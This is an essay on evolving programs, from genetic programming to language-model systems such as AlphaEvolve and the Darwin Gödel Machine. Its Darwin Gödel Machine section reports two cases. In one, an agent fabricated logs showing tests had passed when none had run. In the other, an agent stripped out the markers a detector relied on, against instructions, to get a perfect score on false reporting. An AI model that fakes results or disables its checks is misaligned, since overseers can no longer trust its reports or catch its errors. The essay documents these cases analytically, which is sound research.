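When both systems got only examples, PushGP solved slightly more problems than GPT-4o. It also solved five that GPT-4o failed with every prompt, including Snow Day, which asks how much snow will be on the ground after some hours of falling and melting. PushGP solved that one in 12 runs. But six of the 17 problems PushGP solved were solved in at most three runs out of 100, whereas GPT-4o was often right every time when it had both a description and examples. For instance, it always reversed the words of five or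 more letters in a sentence, a problem PushGP never solved.

These totals are weak evidence about the best current models, because the version of GPT-4o tested dates from August 2024. They also don't show that the model worked out its solutions from scratch, because most PSB2 problems come from public websites, and Hernandez and colleagues note that in an earlier comparison GPT-4o did well mainly on problems that appear often online. Still, the results show that GP remains useful for some small problems when a person has examples but no description.

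*Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) argues that the PSB1 problems are realistic because they are about as complex as the individual functions in real software, which programmers are supposed to keep small. That seems fair for single functions, but an application may consist of thousands of them, and deciding what each should do is a large part of designing it. Helmuth and Spector themselves write that current GP systems have trouble scaling to larger programs.

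### Why evolution did not scale to whole applications

One reason is that the computer has to run every candidate. Helmuth and Kelly recommend a budget of 60 million program executions for each attempt at a PSB2 problem, enough for 1,000 programs, each run on 200 examples, in each of 300 generations. On the problem called Basement, a generation took about 250 seconds, so a full run would take about 21 hours. Only one run in 100 succeeded. At that rate, finding one correct program takes about 87 days of computing. The shortest version of the successful program had 18 instructions.

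If the candidates were versions of an application whose tests take a minute, a run of the same size would take 208 days to test its 300,000 candidates. A thousand computers could share the work and finish in five hours, so the time each test takes isn't prohibitive by itself. But a larger program also needs a longer search. PushGP could choose from 117 instructions for Basement, which allows about 10³⁷ sequences of 18 instructions and 10⁷⁴ sequences of 36. Many of these sequences do the same thing, and selection avoids most of the useless ones. Without selection, searching sequences just two instructions longer would take more than a thousand times as much computing power.

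The guidance is weak because most changes to a program make it worse or make no difference. We can see this in parent A from the earlier example, `(+ (* x x) 1)`, whose total error was 4. Suppose a mutation replaces one symbol with another of the same kind, so that + becomes \* or x becomes 1, or the reverse. There are five such mutations:

| Mutated program | Formula | Total error |
|---|---|---|
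| `(* (* x x) 1)` | x² | 6 |
| `(+ (+ x x) 1)` | 2x + 1 | 4 |
| `(+ (* 1 x) 1)` | x + 1 | 6 |
| `(+ (* x 1) 1)` | x + 1 | 6 |
| `(+ (* x x) x)` | x² + x | 4 |

Three of them increase the error and the other two leave it unchanged, but a larger change, such as the crossover with parent B, can bring the program to the target in one step.

Many random changes to a real program leave it working. Eric Schulte and his colleagues made random changes to 22 programs, and in 2014 they reported that more than 30 percent of the changes did not affect the test results. These neutral changes can be useful because they make a population of programs more varied, which makes different next steps possible. But they don't show which direction is better, and the damage from the other changes adds up. If 30 percent of changes are harmless and their effects are independent, ten random changes together will be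 harmless about six times in a million. Evolution therefore has to move in small steps, and a large program needs a great many of them.

Even when a change helps, the score doesn't show which part of the program deserves the credit. Minsky raised this problem about Friedberg's machine, and it gets worse as programs grow. If an application with a thousand functions produces a wrong total, the fault may lie in any function that contributed to it.

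PushGP's designers reduced the problem by not adding the errors together. Their method, lexicase selection, puts the test cases in random order, keeps the programs that do best on the first case, then keeps the best of these on the second, and so on until it has chosen a parent. A program that handles a rare case well can have offspring even if its total error is high. The version that Hernandez and colleagues used applies only a quarter of the examples in each generation, which allows 1,200 generations for the same 60 million executions. This change in selection is probably the main reason PushGP's total rose from 13 to 17. However, lexicase selection only shows which tests a program passes, not which instructions made it pass them.

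Human programmers get around this by dividing the work. They specify each function separately and can test it on its own, so when a test fails, they have only a small piece of code to check. Koza evolved subroutines to try to get a similar division automatically. Helmuth and Spector write that GP still needs better ways to generate the modular, hierarchical structures that human software depends on. If people design that structure and let GP fill in the functions, they have done much of the work that Bentley hoped to hand over.

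Genetic improvement mostly avoids these difficulties because it begins with a structure that works, and its edits reuse code that already has a purpose. But it can't replace designed software, since it needs designed software to start from.

### What did displace hand-written code

Programmers write much less code by hand than they did in 2003, but not because of evolution. In April 2026 The Decoder reported, in *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, that language models produce three quarters of Google's new code. This is Google's own figure and covers only new code, so people may still have written most of the company's existing software.

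The models learned from programs that people had written. According to Hernandez and colleagues, the model that Copilot descends from trained on 159 gigabytes of code from 54 million public repositories. Training adjusts the model to predict how a text continues. A programmer can then describe a task, and the model produces code one piece at a time.

This partly explains why models succeeded where GP stalled. A model can write a plausible function without first running thousands of failed versions. Its training code shows how people divide programs into functions, which names they use and which changes tend to go together, so its proposals are far more likely to work than random edits. Bentley looked for a way past the complexity ceiling in processes that don't need human design, but the method that spread relies on a very large number of human designs.

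With code of this kind, the programmer decides what to ask for and whether to accept the result, but doesn't choose each statement. The code usually isn't bred in Koza's sense either, because there is no population of competing programs and no fitness function to select the winner. Matthias's programmer, who starts an evolutionary process and takes what it produces, is therefore rare in ordinary software development. Systems such as AlphaEvolve combine the two methods by having a language model propose changes to programs and using an automatic score to select which programs to keep.

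## What changes when a language model proposes the mutations?

Random mutations don't depend on how a program fails. None of the five single-symbol changes to `(+ (* x x) 1)` brought it closer to x² + x + 1, but the program's errors suggest a repair. It returns 2, 1, 2 and 5 where the right answers are 1, 1, 3 and 7. The missing amounts are −1, 0, 1 and 2, which are the values of x at the four points, so adding x solves the problem. A language model that receives the program and its results can often make this kind of repair. Turing expected his experimenter to do the same. In the newer systems, a model does this part of the experimenter's work, and the rest of the loop remains evolutionary.

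### One turn of the loop

The best-known of these systems is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that starts from a store of programs and their scores. At first the store holds only a program that a person supplied, whereas Koza's runs begin with random programs. The store keeps growing, while in Koza's runs each generation replaces the last. The computer also runs many turns of AlphaEvolve's loop in parallel, without waiting for a generation to finish.

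In each turn, the computer draws one program to improve and a few others as inspiration. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, along with instructions and any background the user adds, such as equations or research papers. In classic GP, the scores help decide which programs become parents but don't affect how the child is made from them. Here the model can use the scores as evidence of what to change.

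The model then replies with an edit, which gives a passage to find in the program and its replacement. This step replaces both mutation and crossover, because a model with several programs in its prompt can use an idea from one in another. Novikov and colleagues consider handwritten mutation and crossover rules a weakness of classic GP, since they are hard to design and may miss what matters in a particular field. The user doesn't have to list primitives either, because an edit may use anything the programming language offers. As a result, nothing guarantees closure, and some candidates crash.

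Next, an automatic evaluator runs the new program and scores it. This step has changed least, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the evaluator the fitness function. It can work in stages, so that a candidate must pass quick tests before the computer runs slow ones. Users can also have a second model grade qualities that are hard to compute, such as simplicity, although the score then depends partly on that model's judgment.

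Finally, the computer selects which programs to keep. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs that rank near the top go back into the store. To keep near-copies from filling it, the system can divide programs into "islands" that evolve separately, and it can keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. Koza's tournaments also preserved variety, but only because weaker programs could be selected by chance.

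A large model needs considerable computing for each proposal, while a GP mutation needs almost none, so the newer systems make fewer and better attempts. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals, compared with the 300,000 candidates in a full PushGP run. If each test takes a minute, one computer can test 5,000 candidates in three and a half days but would need 208 days for 300,000. Testing fewer candidates makes slow tests practical, and Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible.

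### From Evolution through Large Models to AlphaEvolve

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the idea to Evolution through Large Models, a 2022 paper by Joel Lehman and colleagues, who used a model trained on code as the mutation operator. They evolved short Python programs that lay out simulated walking robots. In 2023 Google DeepMind followed with FunSearch, which evolved functions for constructing mathematical objects and for making decisions such as which container to put an item in. Novikov and colleagues compare it with AlphaEvolve, its successor:

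| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to test a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many accelerator chips at once |
| Proposals from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Models | Small ones; larger ones brought no benefit | The best available; better ones improve the results |
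| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, test results and background material |
| Scores | One | One or several |

FunSearch gained nothing from a larger model, which suggests its results depended mostly on the number of attempts. The quality of each proposal matters much more in AlphaEvolve.

### What users of AlphaEvolve mark and measure

To prepare a program for AlphaEvolve, an engineer puts one comment before each section of code that may change and another after it. The code between the comments is the starting solution, and the rest stays fixed. The starting code must run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. The engineer also writes the evaluator, a function that returns one or more scores, where higher is better. For example, if the task is to find a large graph with a certain property, the evaluator runs the evolved code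 to produce a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size.

In that example, the user wants the graph and needs the program only to find it. The same is true of AlphaEvolve's most famous result, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual method for 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes seven. Applying it twice, first to 2 × 2 blocks and then within them, handles 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

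AlphaEvolve started from a standard optimization program that searches for methods of multiplying matrices. Across 15 mutations, it changed how the program chose its starting values, adjusted them and measured its errors. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it achieved and how often it achieved that number. It also rounded the numbers in each method to the nearest whole or half number to make sure that the method was exact.

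This was the first improvement in 56 years, but only in a particular setting. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but unlike Strassen's, they can't be used repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. Another system had also reached 47 for arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0 and 1. AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes, including a 3 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 7 matrix, where it reduced the count from 66 to 63. For 3 × 3 matrices, it only matched the best known count of 23.

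Novikov and colleagues also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. In 11 dimensions, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Some of the other gains were tiny, such as on a problem posed by Paul Erdős, where the system lowered the best known bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which the system made progress and advised the team on how to state them.

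The engineering results are easier to value. Google's data centers have to assign each computing job to a machine, and a bad assignment can leave a machine with plenty of free memory but no processor capacity to go with it. AlphaEvolve evolved a formula that ranks the available machines. If a job needs a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

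−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

A machine scores −3 if the job would take half of its processor capacity and half of its memory. If the job would take half of the processor capacity but only a tenth of the memory, the machine scores −5.8, because most of the memory would be left without processors to use it. Engineers developed the formula in a simulator based on past workloads and tested it on more recent ones before introducing it. It recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources on average. It can't send a job to an unsuitable machine, because it only ranks machines that the existing scheduler has approved.

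In another project, AlphaEvolve changed how Google's software divides large matrix multiplications into pieces. The change sped up these operations by 23 percent on average and shortened the training of Gemini, the model behind AlphaEvolve, by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve also made a key routine for running a language model 32 percent faster. The evaluator compared each version of the routine with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a chip design, and the chip's designers approved the change, but it was less useful because existing tools found the same saving at a later stage.

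Google DeepMind now treats AlphaEvolve as part of its regular infrastructure. The company's report *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) credits the system with a 20 percent cut in the extra data that the database Spanner writes to storage. In a power-grid problem, AlphaEvolve helped a neural network find feasible solutions in over 88 percent of cases, up from 14 percent.

Outside companies got limited access in December 2025, and the system has been generally available on Google Cloud since July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, give results from early customers. The payments company Klarna doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines after three weeks and nearly 6,000 candidate programs. The retailer Coolblue reduced the error of its demand forecasts by over 5 percent in 200 iterations. These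 are the customers' own figures, and the announcement, which is meant to sell the product, mentions no failed projects. Still, they show that companies now use the method on commercial problems, not only mathematical puzzles.

The method does not depend on Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

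### A speed record for training

A smaller experiment shows more clearly what such a run involves. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Between June 2024 and August 2025, programmers cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) gave the leading program to an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve and used OpenAI's o3 to propose edits. The system produced about 900 programs over 90 iterations.

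The best program finished in 172.68 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the previous record. Its main change was to store some large tables of numbers at lower precision, which makes them faster to process. The gain of 2.5 seconds, or 1.4 percent, is small, but the last human improvement had saved only 1.5 seconds. Part of the new gain may be luck, since choosing the fastest of many timed programs favors those that happened to run fast when they were measured.

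Jin and colleagues let the model edit any part of the program, but at run time the evaluator restored the training data, the test data and the formula for measuring errors, so that a program could not improve its score by making the test easier. The restriction also ruled out legitimate new ways of calculating the error during training, but they accepted this limit to keep the score trustworthy.

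During the run, selection used the average time per training step multiplied by the final error as a substitute for the total time. This measure favors faster steps rather than fewer steps, and the winning change made the steps faster.

### How much does selection add?

If a language model can propose good programs, perhaps one could ask it many times and keep the best answer. Minsky compared Friedberg's machine with drawing programs at random. When a model proposes the mutations, the corresponding baseline is to sample proposals independently from the same model. This baseline is much harder to beat than random drawing because many of the proposals will be sensible.

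Novikov and colleagues made roughly this comparison. In a version of AlphaEvolve that they called "no evolution", they gave the model the same initial program every time instead of drawing from the store. This version did worse than the full system on both matrix multiplication and the spheres problem. It could still produce and score many candidates, but it couldn't build on the good ones.

If a model proposed each of the 15 mutations in the matrix project once in 20 attempts, a system that kept every success would need about 300 attempts to collect them all, whereas Campaigne's multiplication gives 20¹⁵ attempts to get all 15 at once. The real difference is smaller, because a model can make several related changes at once and some of the 15 may have been unnecessary.

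This is good evidence that selection helped on those two problems, with the models of early 2025. But the developers chose the problems, and AlphaEvolve set records on both. They also found that results got worse when they used only a small model or left the background material out of the prompt, so selection wasn't the only thing that mattered. A stronger model might need fewer intermediate steps, and researchers were still comparing evolutionary search with independent sampling in October 2026. The speedrun result can't show which works better, because all 900 of its programs came from the full loop.

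### Agents that edit their own code

In AlphaEvolve, the program that evolves is separate from the system that changes it, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine combines the two. Its name refers to a theoretical machine, proposed by computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

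The system evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. The model stays the same while the code around it evolves. That code determines the agent's tools, its instructions and how it goes about a task. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files.

To make each new agent, the computer picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent's model examines records of tasks the parent failed, suggests a new feature and adds it to a copy of the parent's code. The copy then attempts a set of programming tasks. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

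This tolerance was useful. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents, and a hill climber would have discarded them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder. Progress also slowed when they kept the archive but had the original agent make all the changes, so the self-editing helped too.

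After 80 new agents and about two weeks of computing, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Among other changes, the new agents could edit single passages instead of whole files, and some made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

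The best agent scored 38 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during evolution, but only 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench score may also be somewhat too high, because it comes from a subset that guided the search. But the improvement wasn't confined to the tasks in the search. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot, about twice the original agent's rate. With a newer model that hadn't been part of the run, it scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench, compared with 19 percent for the original agent.

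Because the agents ran code that nobody had reviewed, Zhang and colleagues isolated them from the rest of the computer, limited their running time and network access, supervised the experiments, and kept a record of every change. They reported no sign of malicious behavior, but they did find false evidence.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by the company that helped develop the system, describes cases in which an agent was supposed to run software tests, but the model instead wrote text that looked like a test log with every test passed. No test had run. The text stayed in the agent's working record, and the agent later treated it as proof that the code worked. Sakana AI counts this as cheating. It could also be an ordinary error that can occur without evolution, since the underlying model tended to invent such output when its input became very long.

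Selection played a clearer part when Zhang and colleagues ran the system again, this time scoring agents on whether they had stopped falsely reporting tool use. Their detector relied on markers that the agent's code added to the record whenever a tool really ran. One agent reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 without solving it. A modification had removed the markers, against explicit instructions, so the detector found no false reports. A system that returned the highest-scoring program would have chosen the second agent. Zhang and colleagues found the exploit in the record of changes.

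*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, so a mediocre agent with promising offspring can be worth developing. Agents in the original system could not change its rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. In Hyperagents, another successor from 2026 covered in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

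Live-SWE-Agent, from 2025, changes its own tools while it works on a task, whereas an AlphaEvolve run returns a program that engineers can examine before they release it. Whether a system evolves in use depends on how people deploy it. They could stop a Darwin Gödel Machine and treat its best agent as finished software, or let it keep changing itself while it works for customers.

### What people still decide

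Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius list only two things a user of AlphaEvolve must provide: a starting program, with the editable parts marked, and an evaluator. This list is shorter than Koza's mainly because the model already knows the programming language and many ways to use it. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead the system to valid solutions. They recognized many requirements only after early runs produced results that violated them.

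People also decide what to do with the winning program, as Google's experts and chip designers did. In the Google Cloud announcement, Dmitrii Batkovich of JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, says that JetBrains engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

Users have less control over the source of variation than they had in Koza's system. Koza's user chose every primitive and could work out in advance what that choice ruled out. An AlphaEvolve user can choose a model and write instructions for it, but another team trained the model, and nobody can list the edits it might propose. The user can still restrict edits to marked passages and use the evaluator to control which ones survive.

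## Can a person read an evolved program?

When a program is evolved before release, the run ends by returning its code, which the creator can study for as long as he likes. Matthias's claim that the creator of evolved software does not know its exact code is therefore not literally true of such a program, though the creator may not learn much from reading it. In *Out of Control* (1994), Kevin Kelly printed one of Koza's evolved programs in full and called it incomprehensible, even to a mathematician or programmer.

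### The two spirals

The program takes the coordinates x and y of a point and decides which of two intertwined spirals the point lies on. Koza started with 10,000 random programs, had the computer score them on about 200 points, and went on vacation. By the time he returned, the computer had found a program that classified every point correctly.

It has 179 nodes, including 26 sines and 11 conditionals. A conditional has the form `(IFLTE a b c d)`, which returns c if a is less than or equal to b, and otherwise d. Here is one of them:

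`(IFLTE (+ Y Y) (+ X Y) (- X Y) (+ Y Y))`

It compares 2y with x + y, which is the same as comparing y with x, so it returns x − y if y is at most x and 2y otherwise. Other pieces are just as easy to simplify. The percent sign stands for protected division, so `(% Y Y)` equals 1. It appears twice, both times in a test of whether 1 is at most sin(sin(y/0.304))/x. The sine of a sine always lies between about −0.84 and 0.84, so the test can succeed only if x is also in that range.

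Putting the pieces together is harder. The second half of the program contains almost the same conditional as the one above, but with `Y` in place of the first `(+ Y Y)`. This version compares y with x + y, so it tests whether x is at least 0. The program compares the result of each version with x², and it reaches the second comparison only if the first result was greater than x². A reader has to work through four cases to find that the second result is then also greater than x² exactly when "y is at most x" and "x is at least 0" are both true or both false. That accounts for four of the 11 conditionals, and it still has no obvious connection with spirals.

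Following the program for a single point is much easier. At x = 1 and y = 0, most of it drops out and the result is sin(sin(1)), or about 0.75. A reader could trace all 200 points this way and describe every step correctly without learning why these sines and comparisons separate two spirals.

Koza went back through the program's ancestors and eventually worked out how it approached the problem. Each program differs from its parent by a single exchange of branches, so one can see which exchange corrected which points. This method requires a record of the ancestors, which somebody has to decide to keep. Danny Hillis evolved sorting programs but could not explain how they worked.

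Understanding a program can therefore mean having its code, being able to describe its steps, or being able to explain why those steps solve the problem. Matthias's claim about the exact code concerns only the first of these, and people nearly always have the code. With the spirals program, they at first lack an explanation of why its steps work.

### Why evolved code gets long

Kelly writes that almost any high-school algebra student could describe the spirals in one elegant line, and that Koza's run could not have found it because nothing favored simple solutions. The choice of primitives was another reason. The formula uses a point's distance r from the center and its angle θ. If the spirals widen evenly, cos(θ − r/a) is 1 everywhere on one spiral and −1 everywhere on the other, where a depends on how fast they widen. But calculating r and θ from x and y takes a square root and an arctangent,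 and the evolved program contains only arithmetic, sines and comparisons. If Koza had supplied r and θ as variables, a program of eight nodes could have separated the spirals. The choice of primitives affects how readable a program can be, as well as whether it can work.

Kelly is right that selection did not favor clarity. Two programs with the same outputs get the same score, even if one is clumsy. Koza found that evolved programs often contained a faulty section and another that corrected its effects. If a program returns x² + x + 2 and the right answer is x² + x + 1, subtracting 1 at the end works as well as removing the extra 1.

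Evolved programs also tend to bloat, meaning they keep growing without a matching gain in fitness. One explanation is that there are more long programs than short ones. With the primitives +, \*, x and 1, 20 programs of seven nodes and 252 programs of nine nodes equal x² + x + 1. All 252 of the longer programs contain a pointless multiplication by 1. If a run moves at random among programs with perfect scores, it will probably end up with a longer one.

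Useless code can even protect a program's descendants. Suppose subtraction is also available, and somebody adds `(* (- x x) B)` to the seven-node program, where B is any branch of 21 nodes. The added code always equals 0, so the program still gets a perfect score, but now has 33 nodes. If crossover picks a node at random, it will pick one in B about 64 percent of the time, and the code it inserts there will make no difference. The short program has no such padding, so crossover is more likely to ruin its offspring. After some generations, most of the surviving programs may be padded.

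Koza reported bloat from the beginning, and *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) still mentions it as a common criticism of GP. People also write programs with unnecessary instructions, but a programmer can usually say what an instruction was meant to do, whereas nobody had a purpose in mind for B.

### What it costs to keep programs short

The simplest remedy is a size limit. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes an evaluator that rejects any formula with more than 30 nodes. The spirals program, at almost six times that size, would be rejected. A limit guarantees short results, but a person has to choose it before knowing how long a good solution needs to be.

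Another remedy is to let the program grow and simplify it afterwards, for example by replacing `(% Y Y)` with 1. This preserves the program's behavior if every replacement is exact, but it removes only clutter, so a complicated method remains complicated. The standard simplification software is also unreliable and sometimes makes formulas longer, so Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues made only trivial simplifications when they measured the size of formulas in *Call for Action* (2025).

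The fitness function can also penalize size. For example, the score might be the total error plus a penalty for each node, where lower is better. In the polynomial problem, the perfect program has seven nodes and no error, while the one-node program `1` has an error of 8. With a penalty of 1 per node, they score 7 and 9, so the perfect program wins, but with a penalty of 2, they score 14 and 10, so the one-node program wins.

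When Koza selected for parsimony, or small size, from the start of a run, he got simple programs that were mediocre or poor. He had some evidence that it was better to find a working program first and then select for smaller versions of it.

Many newer systems keep every program that no other program beats on both size and accuracy, instead of applying a fixed penalty. The user gets a range from short, rough formulas to long, accurate ones, and still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a readable one. A milder method is to favor short programs as parents. *TNLearn* (2026) does this in a search where a language model proposes formulas after seeing earlier ones.

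Koza thought people overrated parsimony, which he called a mere "human esthetic". Nature isn't especially parsimonious either. Kelly gives the example of the nerve circuit that makes a crayfish flip backwards to escape. The circuit works, even though David Stork found that it contains loops that seem superfluous.

Koza is right about running the program, since a computer executes 179 nodes as reliably as eight. But unlike a crayfish, a program also needs people to repair it, adapt it to new tasks and predict how it will handle new inputs. Short code makes all of this easier.

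### A circuit that depended on its chip

The spirals program is hard to explain, but its code determines its output. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson (1997) of the University of Sussex described an evolved electronic circuit whose settings alone did not determine its output. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells a user can set to perform various logical functions and connect to their neighbors. The circuit was confined to a corner of 10 × 10 cells, and a string of 1,800 bits specified all their settings.

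The circuit had to distinguish two tones, at 1 and 10 kilohertz, by producing a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the incoming signal, but Thompson didn't provide one, and many people thought the task impossible. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the waves the circuit had to distinguish last about 100,000 times as long.

A genetic algorithm evolved a population of 50 strings. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip, applied ten half-second bursts of the tones, and measured the difference in average output between the tones. The best circuit at generation 220 mostly copied its input. The last unwanted spikes had disappeared by about generation 4,100. Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

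Thompson used a program to find out which cells mattered. It froze cells at a constant output and kept them frozen if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells had to remain active. Some of them had no path to the circuit's output, but freezing them made the circuit perform worse. The most important of these sent its own result nowhere, but freezing it severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

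The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 degrees Celsius in which it had evolved. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 degrees or cooled it to 23.5, the output became unsteady for one of the tones. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the final population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations produced a perfect circuit. The original circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same model.

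Thompson and a colleague later found that the circuit became inactive within 20 nanoseconds of the start of each input pulse, but within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, its output showed how long the pulse had been. Something had measured the time while the circuit was inactive. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect. The researchers' best guess was that a small, unintended store of charge slowly filled or emptied during the pulse.

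Still, they could explain much of the rest. Like Koza, they went back to an ancestor, the first circuit that responded to the frequency at all. They worked out how the final circuit turned a slight difference in its oscillations into a steady output. They also found that the mysterious cells lay along or beside the paths of signals whose timing was critical. Every pulse reset the circuit to a fixed state, so even without a full explanation they could tell an engineer that it was very unlikely to start misbehaving after a long period of normal operation.

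Such experiments largely stopped when the manufacturer discontinued the chip, because makers of later chips kept the meaning of the configuration bits secret. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, resumed them on a newer model whose format others had decoded. They loaded the same oscillator onto four of these chips, and its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 megahertz, a difference of almost 6 percent. They had designed the oscillator by hand, so the test shows that the chips differ, but not how well an evolved circuit would cope with that.

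Thompson had the complete configuration, but the behavior also depended on physical properties that the configuration left out. This matters less for ordinary software, because engineers design digital computers to hide physical differences between machines. The spirals program should classify the points the same way on any computer that runs it correctly.

### Formulas meant for reading

Some people use GP because they can read the results. In symbolic regression, the computer searches for a formula that fits a set of measurements, as in the polynomial example. Other machine learning methods may predict equally well, but a scientist can compare a short formula with known laws, look for physical meaning in its terms and see what it implies outside the range of the data.

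Aldeia and colleagues ran 25 symbolic regression methods, most of them based on GP, 30 times on each of 24 data sets. No method was best on all of them. Half of the data sets came from science, mostly physics and astronomy, and many of them had a known law that the methods could have found. Only one method recovered such a law, the relation between the brightness of certain pulsating stars and the logarithm of their period. On almost every problem, no method found a formula that was both shorter and more accurate than the accepted one.

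The result for Kepler's data on six planets shows how a formula can be readable and still mislead. According to Kepler's third law, the time a planet takes to orbit the sun is proportional to the 1.5th power of its distance, a. The evolved formula closest to the law, in rescaled units, was

1.98 × tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78.

The formula has ten nodes and fits the data almost perfectly, which is not hard with six planets. But tanh levels off at 1, so the formula implies that no planet can have an orbital period above 2.76 units, however far it is from the sun. Kepler's law has no such limit. The advantage of a readable formula is that anyone who knows tanh can see this problem at a glance. But reading this formula can't explain why planets move as they do, because it is wrong about that. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports that symbolic regression methods often produce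 small, accurate formulas that miss the underlying equation.

Even a short formula may need an explanation in words for people without mathematical training. In *Evolving Explanations*, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) tested whether language models can write accurate ones. One copy of a small model described an evolved formula in words, and another copy tried to reconstruct the formula from the description. If the two formulas gave nearly the same results at 200 points, the description passed. If not, the first copy described the formula again in more detail, up to a complete account of every term.

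A description passed in 84 percent of the 250 runs. The descriptions in the other 16 percent weren't necessarily bad, since the second copy may have misread some good ones. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether a human reader would have understood the descriptions.

Its most interesting result is that a description can be completely faithful to a formula that is wrong. On one artificial data set, the formulas accounted for only 12 to 30 percent of the variation, but 90 percent of the runs produced a faithful description. On another, the computer always found the product of two variables, which was easy to describe and accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation, but the true function also contained a square root and two other variables.

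### Programs evolved with language models

When a language model proposes the mutations, the result usually looks more like ordinary code. The model learned from programs that people wrote for other people to read, so it tends to use meaningful names, separate functions and comments. Some results are also easy to explain, such as AlphaEvolve's one-line formula for ranking machines.

Code evolved in this way can still grow too complicated. In *Code Evolution Graphs*, Van Stein and Kotthoff (2025) found that language models tend to write more complex code when prompted repeatedly, and that the added complexity sometimes hurts performance. This resembles bloat, but the extra code comes from a model's revisions rather than from a random exchange.

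Long runs also produce more programs than anyone can read. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for this problem that gives an overview of the whole population, explains the code of individual programs and lets users compare them. Users can also suggest a change, merge programs or ban an approach. In effect, the interface makes it easier to trace a program's ancestors, as Koza did for the spirals program.

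A language model can also tidy up the code afterwards. In the experiments in *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), language models repeatedly rewrote programs to make them more readable. The changes settled down after a while, even when the original had meaningless names or no comments. A model could presumably do the same for the spirals program, but to give a branch a useful name, it would have to work out what the branch contributes. If it guessed wrong, the program would be easier to read, but the name would mislead readers about what the branch does.

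The same risk exists during evolution. Suppose a function called `smallest_first` sorts a list of jobs, and the model reverses the order without changing the name. If the new order gives a better score, the program survives with a misleading function name. An evaluator that only runs the code gives the same score whether or not the names and comments are accurate. The model has some tendency to keep them accurate because it learned from code in which they usually were, but selection doesn't reinforce that tendency.

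Models can help find such mistakes. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) reports that all the models tested could point out when confusing names didn't fit the algorithm. However, those names also made the models' ratings of the code's quality fluctuate widely. The method of Mayrhuber and colleagues suggests a stricter test. One could give a second model only a function's name and comments, have it write the function from scratch, and compare the outputs of the two versions. If `smallest_first` actually puts the largest job first, running both versions on a short list of jobs would reveal it.

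## Can an evolved program be checked without being understood?

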